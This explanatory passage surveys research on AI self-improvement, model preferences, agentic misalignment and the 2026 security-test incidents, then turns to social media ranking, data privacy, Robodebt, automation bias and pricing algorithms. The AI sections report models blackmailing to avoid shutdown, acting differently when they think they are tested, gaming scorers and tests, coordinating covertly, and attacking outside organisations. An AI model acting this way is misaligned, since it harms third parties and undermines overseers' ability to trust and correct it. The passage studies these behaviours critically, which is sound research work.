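The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces most random mutation with deliberate changes. It evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the software that determines which tools and steps the model uses. As *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) explains, the system keeps an archive of earlier agents. In each round, it picks parents from the archive, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent takes a set of programming tests and joins the archive if it still works. Weak agents can stay because they sometimes have strong descendants.

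After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of one set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The underlying language model never changed, so the improvement came from the code around it.

This is still domesticated evolution because, as Boudry pointed out, people chose the tests. The agents also couldn't alter the rules for picking parents or maintaining the archive. One agent still cheated by removing a test's markers, but people could find out what it had done by reading its code.

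Later systems have loosened some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes successors in which agents can also edit the procedure for making improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. This measure is closer to biological fitness, because a trait can spread by making an agent's descendants more successful even if it doesn't help the agent itself. But people still supply the tests and the computers, so none of these systems shows what would evolve without people.

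### Whether models have consistent preferences

Tierra and Avida show how selection affects a population, while experiments on language models usually test whether a single model has goals.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for interests in AI models' stated preferences. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

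They then checked whether a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, could account for the choices. In their version, each outcome has an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For example, if *x* has an average value one point higher than *y* and both squared spreads are 0.5, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time.

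The fit improved as models got larger. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1% of sets. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Some models moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves were copied. Larger models also valued futures less if someone had reversed their strongest preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes. But most of the larger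 models strongly disfavoured gaining power by force.

Different companies' models also became more alike as they grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, what people have written about AI may be enough to explain a preference for copying similar AIs, without a history of selection among AIs.

### What the preferences can't explain

One criticism is that a single ranking describes the choices less well than it seems to. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and all outcomes are equally subject to random error, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this rule on choices that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, made in moral dilemmas. The model broke the rule more often than random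 error would explain, and several rankings predicted its choices better than one.

This means that low rates of contradiction aren't enough to show that a model has one set of values. It doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, though, because their formula allows some outcomes to have a larger spread than others. If the model's answers about C varied much more than its answers about A and B, it could pick A over C only about 71% of the time and still have a single ranking.

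Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found larger inconsistencies when models had to give amounts of money. If someone would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, $50 should compensate them for taking the second instead of the first. Six models gave answers about flights, apartments and hotels that no single utility function could reproduce. However, the models were estimating another person's preferences, so the result is weaker evidence about any preferences of their own.

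The most damaging evidence concerns whether models act on their preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the choice experiment with seven models and found rankings that predicted 94% of the choices not used to build them. They then gave each model a writing task and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was the best. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other language models judged the work without knowing which kind of outcome the writer had been promised.

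| What the prompt changed | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51% |
| Strong encouragement to do well instead of none | 77% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 41% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the seven models did better on any of the four tasks. The models clearly wrote better when a prompt encouraged them to, but the prospect of getting what they said they preferred made no detectable difference.

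A goal, unlike a ranking, has to affect behaviour when circumstances change. By that standard, most of the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured don't look like goals. In the last row of the table, however, the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid supporting. Training may therefore give models some values that affect their work, even if their rankings of countries or religions don't.

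### Models that face replacement

*Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, tested what models would do when someone planned to replace them. Each model played "Alex", an AI that managed email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. It learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Anthropic arranged the story so that blackmail appeared to be the only way to prevent the shutdown. For example, the chief executive was unreachable, and colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind.

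In the main version, Anthropic instructed the model to promote American interests, and Kyle planned to replace it with a model that had the opposite aim. Anthropic ran this version 100 times with each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%, but GPT-4o did so in only 15% and Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10%. Llama 4 Maverick never did with the original prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

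Models from the same company could therefore behave very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable AI will fight to survive. Anthropic also deliberately removed the harmless options, which it says the models generally preferred when available. The rates are for models from 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

Anthropic also varied the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. No model misbehaved when both were absent, but either one alone led some models to misbehave. In the versions with a threat but no conflict, Anthropic gave the model no particular objective, and the replacement was a better model with the same priorities.

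In another experiment, Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. The model used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in about 7% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

In other tests, AI models have copied themselves.

### Two incidents in 2026

The behaviour in Anthropic's study took place inside a fictional company. In the summer of 2026, agents undergoing computer-security tests acted against real organisations.

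In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a security test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through a shared message board, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

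They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. Around 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, and the agents most active on the message board usually had impossible tasks. The agents knew the attack was outside the assignment, but this rarely stopped them.

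Some agents also damaged or ended their own runs to get information for the others. Many of them believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose. At least one gave up a very large remaining budget after other agents urged it to. Agents that put their own survival first wouldn't have done this.

These findings are limited because Wijk and colleagues used another AI model to classify the motives and didn't have time to check its work closely. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what caused its behaviour.

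The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar conduct on a smaller scale. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one agent's sustained effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempts failed, partly because a human reviewer rejected some code.

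People ended both incidents, but only once they knew there was a reason to step in. The delay harmed Hugging Face, which had never agreed to be part of the test. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

### A goal, an assignment or a story

One possible explanation for these results is that the models have a goal of their own, such as continuing to run. Another is *overpursuit*, in which a model pursues the task people gave it by means they would not have accepted. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". Boudry suggests that the model may instead be continuing a familiar story, such as one about a threatened machine that turns on people.

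Overpursuit fits the Hugging Face attack best. The agents had a test to pass, many could not pass it honestly, and most of their actions were aimed at the score. But overpursuit doesn't fully explain why agents gave up their own runs to help others. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so the agents may have treated requests from other agents as part of the job. That would also be a kind of overpursuit, but of an assignment that had become much broader than the original.

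Overpursuit of the assigned task explains the results of Anthropic's study less well. When the replacement is a better model with the same priorities, shutting down the old one doesn't endanger the task, and blackmail to prevent the shutdown doesn't help the company. The remaining explanations are that the model has a survival goal or that it is continuing a story. The scenario certainly resembles a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event, since it includes a secret affair, a deadline and an unreachable boss.

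The higher rate of blackmail in situations that Claude Opus 4 called real may not count against the story reading. A model that decides it is in a test could be continuing a different story, in which an AI knows that people are watching and behaves well. AISI's evidence doesn't settle the matter either, since AISI reports a mixed picture of how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

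Experimenters could distinguish between the readings by changing one feature of a situation at a time. The table shows roughly what each reading predicts about the misbehaviour.

| Change | Goal of its own | Overpursuit | Familiar story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task becomes easy to finish honestly | Continues | Mostly stops | Continues if the dramatic details remain |
| An equally good replacement will finish the task | Continues | Stops | Depends on the plot |
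| Plain wording replaces the dramatic details | Continues | Continues | Fades |
| Misbehaving would make the task fail | Continues | Stops | Depends on the plot |

AISI has a little evidence on the first change. Some prompts misled the agent into believing that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits, which probably encouraged it to exceed them. But in some runs it exceeded them even though it had the instructions it needed. An impossible task therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a possible task can still be hard enough that cheating looks easier.

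Zhou and Ackerman's method could test for a survival goal without placing the model in a story. Experimenters could tell a model that the company will keep it running if its translation wins, then compare that translation with one it produces when the prize is a new laptop for the office. If the model consistently did better work to avoid replacement, and prizes that kept other models running had no effect, it would be much less convincing to explain survival behavior as the model following a story. The null results so far all concern funding for outside causes, so they don't rule out a survival goal.

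Evidence about training would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs, which strengthen whatever behaviour scores well, encouraged the misconduct. This suspicion is reasonable because, according to an OpenAI presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

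If agents that cheated in training got higher scores, training would have strengthened cheating, just as scoring rewarded the program that deleted its answer files. Cheating would then be close to a selected tendency, whether or not the model had any goal of its own. OpenAI could check this by retraining copies of an earlier version of the model on solvable tasks that a person has inspected for loopholes. If the copies didn't cheat, bad tests would be enough to explain the cheating. If they still cheated, the cause would have to be elsewhere, perhaps in the text the model first learned from.

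## Field studies of attention, choice and privacy on online platforms

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a better score. Social media companies also give their software a score to raise, based on what users do with each post. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a post for at least two minutes.

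Such a recommender learns from records of what each user did with past posts. It estimates how likely a user is to take each action on a new post, multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers have chosen, and adds up the results. It puts the posts with the highest totals first.

Suppose a platform ranks posts by expected points, counting a reply as 10 points and a like as 1. A reader has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.3. She has a 5% chance of liking a stranger's insult to her political party and a 6% chance of replying, so the insult scores 0.65 and appears above the photo. She may reply only because the insult annoyed her, but the platform records annoyed and pleased replies the same way. Engagement is therefore a proxy for what people want, and researchers can check how accurate it is by asking them.

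### What Twitter's ranking changed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from people's own choices about whom to follow.

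The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings of the newest tweets varied. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
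| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but for political content, the ranking selected tweets they said they wanted less.

Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by which ones users said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform choosing from millions might do better.

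The audit also couldn't show whether the ranking has lasting effects. In 2023, a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that their ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents. A more targeted change did have an effect during the 2024 US election campaign, when the computer scientist Tiziano Piccardi and his colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down some X users' feeds and up others'. After ten days, users' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, according to their 2025 paper in *Science*. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation, which suggests that outsiders could offer people some control over a feed.

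Twitter ranked posts by engagement, and its wish for longer visits is enough to explain why. The angrier politics looks more like a side effect than something anyone there wanted, much as bad legs are a side effect of breeding chickens to grow fast. The owners could reduce the anger by changing the ranking weights.

The habits of people who post may be harder to change. They can see which posts attract replies and imitate them, so an angry style could spread. If it stayed common for years after a platform had stopped rewarding it, the owners' aims would no longer explain it. An audit that compares two feeds at one moment can't show whether this happens.

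### Time people would rather not have spent

Asking people about single tweets doesn't show whether they want to spend so long reading them. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a 2020 experiment with 1,933 American adults. Participants installed an app that measured their social media use, which the researchers defined as use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About 40% wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, but about 42% didn't want to change it.

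The researchers tested for two things that economists associate with addiction. The first is *habit formation*, in which using something now makes people use it more later. They paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the others.

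The second is a *self-control problem*, in which people plan to use something less but don't manage it. Some participants got a tool that let them set daily limits for each app, starting the next day. Although nobody paid them to use it, 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they expected to stick to their plans without it.

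Habits make self-control problems worse. Suppose temptation adds 30 minutes to a person's use every day, and each extra minute today leads to another 0.4 minutes tomorrow. Her excess use will settle at 50 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues used a model that combines the two effects to estimate that self-control problems accounted for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The figure was below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%.

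This is fairly direct evidence of divergence, since it compares what people do with what they would choose in advance. But the harm seems modest for most adults. The payments improved an overall measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. In another experiment, reported by Allcott and others in 2025, five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar measure by about 0.05 standard deviations.

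Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse in the United States costs about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People can therefore use a platform more than they want to and still be better off with it than without it, at least if everyone else's behaviour stays the same.

The participants had chosen to join the study, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. The experiment took place before short videos spread to most platforms, and it included nobody under 18.

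We can't tell from this how much of the 48 minutes comes from the platforms' design, since people also have trouble limiting television and unhealthy food. A company can profit from a weakness it didn't create, and a feature can lengthen visits because people are glad to have it. Researchers could separate these cases by removing one feature at a time, such as autoplay, and asking users several weeks later whether they want it back.

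### Why quitting alone doesn't help

A time limit helps someone who can't stick to her own plan, but not someone who wants to leave a platform and would lose touch with her friends if she did. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied the second problem in 2023 among American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

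The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to give up the platform for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. A computer would then make a random offer, and a selected student would take part only if the offer was high enough. A student who overstated her price could therefore miss a deal she wanted, but she couldn't get a better one. On average, students asked for $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram.

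They then asked the students to suppose they could decide whether all the participating students at their university, themselves included, would leave the platform. The others would receive just enough money to make up for losing it. On average, TikTok users would *pay* $24 for everyone to leave, and Instagram users would pay $6.

The researchers also asked what students would need to leave if they knew that the other participants had been offered money to leave too. For TikTok, the average was $39. Taken together, the three answers give the approximate value of each situation to an average TikTok user, compared with nobody at her university using it:

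| | Others use TikTok | Others stay off |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | +$39 |
| She stays off | −$79 | $0 |

If the others use TikTok, a student who leaves goes from −$24 to −$79, so she wants $55 to do it. If they stay off, she still gains $39 by using it. She is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, but when everyone uses it, they each end up at −$24 instead of the zero they would have if nobody did. Even with perfect self-control, each student could delete the app only for herself, not for everyone.

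The table also suggests that a single agreement to quit wouldn't last, because anyone who came back early would benefit. A lasting solution would need some way to keep people from returning.

Not all users in the study were in this trap. About 60% of TikTok users preferred that everyone leave, but only 46% of Instagram users did. Only about half of the users who started the surveys agreed to take part in the main experiment, and those who refused seemed to like the platforms more. No mass departure took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions, which made this sound likely, came close to deception.

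They repeated the experiment with navigation apps. People wanted to be paid to give these up, even when everyone else would lose them too, which makes it less likely that the method itself produced the negative values for social media. Among Instagram users who would rather live in a world without it, 76% mentioned fear of missing out as a reason for staying, and only 11% mentioned addiction.

A company can profit from this trap by making it more unpleasant to stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone can see who doesn't own an iPhone. But even if a charity ran TikTok, a student could feel left out when her friends used it. Profit therefore explains only part of the trap, and the rest comes from other students' behaviour rather than any goal of the platform's own.

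Parents face a similar problem with phones. The American pledge "Wait Until 8th" asks them not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. It takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed, so no family has to go first. Governments can make such agreements binding. By May 2026, at least 37 US states restricted phones in schools, and Allcott and colleagues cite several studies that found improvements in pupils' wellbeing, their schoolwork or both.

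### When one person's data reveal another's

Privacy has a similar problem, because one person's data can reveal things about other people. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) show how this can make personal data almost worthless to the people who supply it.

Suppose Ana and Beth are identical twins, and a company wants their genetic data. It would pay up to $100 for what it could learn about each of them. Ana values her genetic privacy at $50 and Beth values hers at $300. If they were strangers, Ana would sell and Beth would refuse, which would be the best outcome overall.

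But Ana's sample reveals Beth's genes too. Once Ana sells, Beth has nothing left to protect, so she would accept almost any payment for her own sample. And if Beth is going to sell, Ana has no reason to hold out for $50. The company can get both samples for almost nothing. It gains $200 worth of information, while the twins lose privacy worth $350.

Ana and Beth could agree to refuse, but the company could then offer Ana slightly more than $50 to break the agreement. Beth would still lose her privacy and receive nothing. She could prevent this only by paying Ana more than the company would.

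Most data are less revealing than a twin's genes, but large numbers can make up for that. Suppose everyone in a group shares a trait, and each person's data give only a rough indication of it. If the trait and the random error vary equally, the model gives these results:

| People sharing data | Uncertainty removed about each person | Price of each person's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% |
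| 10 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01% |

The price is expressed as a percentage of what the person would pay to keep the trait completely private. With 100 people, the company learns almost everything about each of them and pays almost nothing, because each person's data add so little to what the others' data already reveal. A low price therefore doesn't show that people don't care about privacy.

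Acemoglu and colleagues find that the market for personal data works well if the data of people who care most about privacy are unrelated to the data of those who sell. If the two are related closely enough, closing the market can make people better off on balance, even counting the company's losses. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. They suggest instead that an intermediary should remove what each person's data reveal about others before a company receives the data.

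People also give away their friends' privacy in practice. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received digital wallets for bitcoin. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a free pizza in return. Students offered the pizza were much less likely to protect their friends' addresses. Students also tended to choose whichever wallet appeared first, even when it conflicted with their stated views on privacy.

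The student got the pizza while her friends bore the loss, so her choice is weak evidence of how much her friends valued their privacy. This weakens one reading of the result, that people care less about privacy than they claim. Giving students more information about the trade-offs didn't bring their choices closer to their stated views, which counts against laws that rely on notices and consent buttons. Even a fully informed friend couldn't protect herself by clicking "refuse", because the student made the choice for her.

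The company buys the data to make a profit, and it pays so little because people's data overlap. Neither explanation requires the data system to have a tendency of its own. People still lose control of their information, because other people's data can reveal what they want to keep secret.

### Zuboff and her critics

The best-known account of why companies collect so much data blames their business model. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argues that Google first used records of people's searches to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, it found that the records it didn't need for this, which she calls "behavioral surplus", could predict which advertisements people would click. Other companies then copied the method.

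She thinks competition pushes these companies to make better predictions. This requires more data, so they start collecting it from homes, cars and bodies as well as from screens. The most reliable way to predict what people will do is to influence it, so the companies eventually begin steering behaviour. One of her examples is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game whose makers charged businesses for bringing players to their doors.

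Zuboff denies that technology made this surveillance inevitable, since the same devices could serve people without sending out data about them. Her account is closer to the view that a system's apparent interests belong to its owners. But she also writes that companies must obey "imperatives", which makes the owners sound less free.

The writer Evgeny Morozov objected that Zuboff's argument is nearly circular, since companies in it behave like surveillance capitalists because surveillance capitalism requires it. He thought ordinary competition for profit explained most of what she described. His objection resembles Elster's demand for a mechanism, and Zuboff can partly supply one. If companies with better predictions sell more advertising, and rivals copy them or shrink, surveillance will spread. She would still need to show that companies that collected less data lost business for that reason.

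The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow argued that Shoshana Zuboff believed too much of what advertising companies claim about their power to change minds. He blamed monopoly instead, because people have few alternatives when a dominant company treats them badly.

The field studies give Doctorow some support on persuasion. Rankings changed people's political feelings only slightly, and self-control problems explained only about a third of social media use. His remedy of breaking up dominant companies looks incomplete, because it wouldn't by itself raise the price of data that reveal other people's secrets. It might also do little for students who feel left out, if students all moved to the same new platform.

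### Changing what pays

If Zuboff is right about the motive, companies should change their designs when they stop being profitable. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The sum is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a thousand such verdicts would cost $6 billion.

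Other measures limit what companies can offer. Australia's 2024 law bans children under 16 from major platforms. This addresses the trap directly if most children comply, but it takes away a service that some of them value, and others may move to less regulated sites. A narrower New York law passed the same year stops platforms from showing under-18s feeds chosen by an algorithm unless a parent agrees.

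For adults, companies could start by making time limits work better. Most phones already have them, but people rarely use them and can usually override them immediately. Allcott and colleagues suggest a short delay before an override takes effect, so that users make the decision when the temptation is weaker. A company that earns money from every extra minute has little reason to offer this unless a law requires it.

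Researchers could use New York's age limit to test how much the ranking matters. They could compare 17-year-olds who have lost the algorithmic feed with 18-year-olds who still have it, and ask both groups how much of their time online they regret. If the younger group regrets much less, the ranking probably caused the difference. If both groups regret about the same amount, they may be staying online mostly because of their friends, and changing the feed won't be enough.

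## Field studies of decisions handed to algorithms

People can scroll past a recommended post, but they can't ignore some other algorithmic decisions, such as whether they owe the government money. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had been overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later investigated how this happened and heard 115 witnesses (The New Daily, 2023).

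### Robodebt

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how the Department of Human Services combined the two sets of earnings data.

1. Software compared the employer's figure with the earnings the person had reported.
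2. If they differed, the department told the person to go online and explain why.
3. If the person didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights.
4. Wherever this average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded a debt, in many cases with a 10% penalty.
5. The department took the money from the person's benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

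Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. The software averages her $13,000 over the whole year, which gives $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She owes $2,600 plus a $260 penalty, although she reported every dollar correctly. An expert who advised the Royal Commission wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

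Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined each file, asked employers for details, and used averaging only in limited circumstances. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they didn't owe money, sometimes with records from five years earlier. The letters didn't explain the basis of the debt, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so people could hardly tell whether it was wrong. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each past year, but the new scheme began with 866,857. In terms of Ashby's law of requisite variety, the department had substituted one formula for officers who could respond to many kinds of working life.

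Officials had several warnings. In 2014, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal sent to cabinet ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. A pilot then suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. In January 2017, a whistleblower reported that staff weren't allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied.

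The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during his 2017 inquiry. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

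In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. That November, the government announced that it would stop basing debts on averages alone, and the Federal Court ruled against it in a test case brought by Deanna Amato. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, which is more than the number repaid, presumably because many had never paid their alleged debts. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. According to the Royal Commission, neither department responded to these deaths with a substantive review of the wider problem.

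Robodebt stayed under its owners' control. The Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, but people could change its rules at any time, and the department paused it in January 2017. It continued because ministers wanted savings and senior officials measured success by completed reviews and money recovered. The software had no goal or selected tendency of its own, but automation let the department pursue far more people than its officers could have, and it removed the officers who would have noticed obvious mistakes.

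Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. But Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept it and keep averaging everyone else's income. The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme but depended on the departments for information. People regained control only when the government's most senior legal adviser and a court rejected the method itself.

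The Royal Commission recommended publishing important tribunal decisions, requiring officials to help the Ombudsman, opening the rules of automated systems to outside experts and creating a body to audit them. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Terry Carney, who ruled against averaging as a tribunal member in 2017, argues that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural reasons governments build such systems. He has a point, since a government that badly wants savings can also ignore an auditor that has no power to stop the scheme.

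### How well people check a machine

After Robodebt, the Australian Government promised to put people back at the centre of human services. Doing so protects the public only if those people notice the machine's mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and told them that an AI system was suggesting classifications. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves, and the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main set.

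| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged most of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The study didn't test the radiologists without suggestions, and real software should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. Radiologists may also take more care when a patient's health depends on the answer.

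Suppose software makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves 100 uncorrected. If seeing the software's answer first means the reviewer catches only 20%, 400 remain, though the organisation can still say that a person approved every decision.

People may also get worse at the task itself. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

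The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. All 19 doctors were highly experienced, so it provides little evidence about trainees who have never worked without AI. If the effect is real, a hospital becomes less able to do without the software as its doctors use it, and switching it off would harm patients more.

Neither study gives any reason to think the software had an interest in being trusted. Hospitals adopt it because it can save time and find disease, and patients may be better off overall. Managers could try to preserve doctors' independent judgment by having them record their own answer before seeing the software's, and by scheduling regular work without it. Both measures would use up some of the time the software saves, so a hospital under pressure to cut costs may drop them.

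### When pricing programs stop competing

Doctors at least approve each decision, but many businesses let software set prices without anyone's approval. In a widely cited 2020 paper, the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues showed in simulations that such programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to.

The simulation had two firms, each with a program that estimated how profitable each possible price would be, given what both firms had charged in the previous round. The program usually picked the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, and it updated its estimates from the results. Although the programs couldn't communicate, they settled on prices that raised profits 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both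 then gradually returned to the high price. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was unclear whether the same thing could happen in a real market.

Fast responses to price cuts make high prices easier to maintain. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €10 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 160 litres an hour, it earns €12.80 an hour until the other matches the cut. Then each sells 100 litres an hour again and earns €8 an hour. If the rival takes ten hours to respond, the first station gains €28 and then loses €28 over the remaining 14 hours of the day. If the rival's software responds after one hour, the first station ends the day €43.20 worse off, so it has no reason to cut its price.

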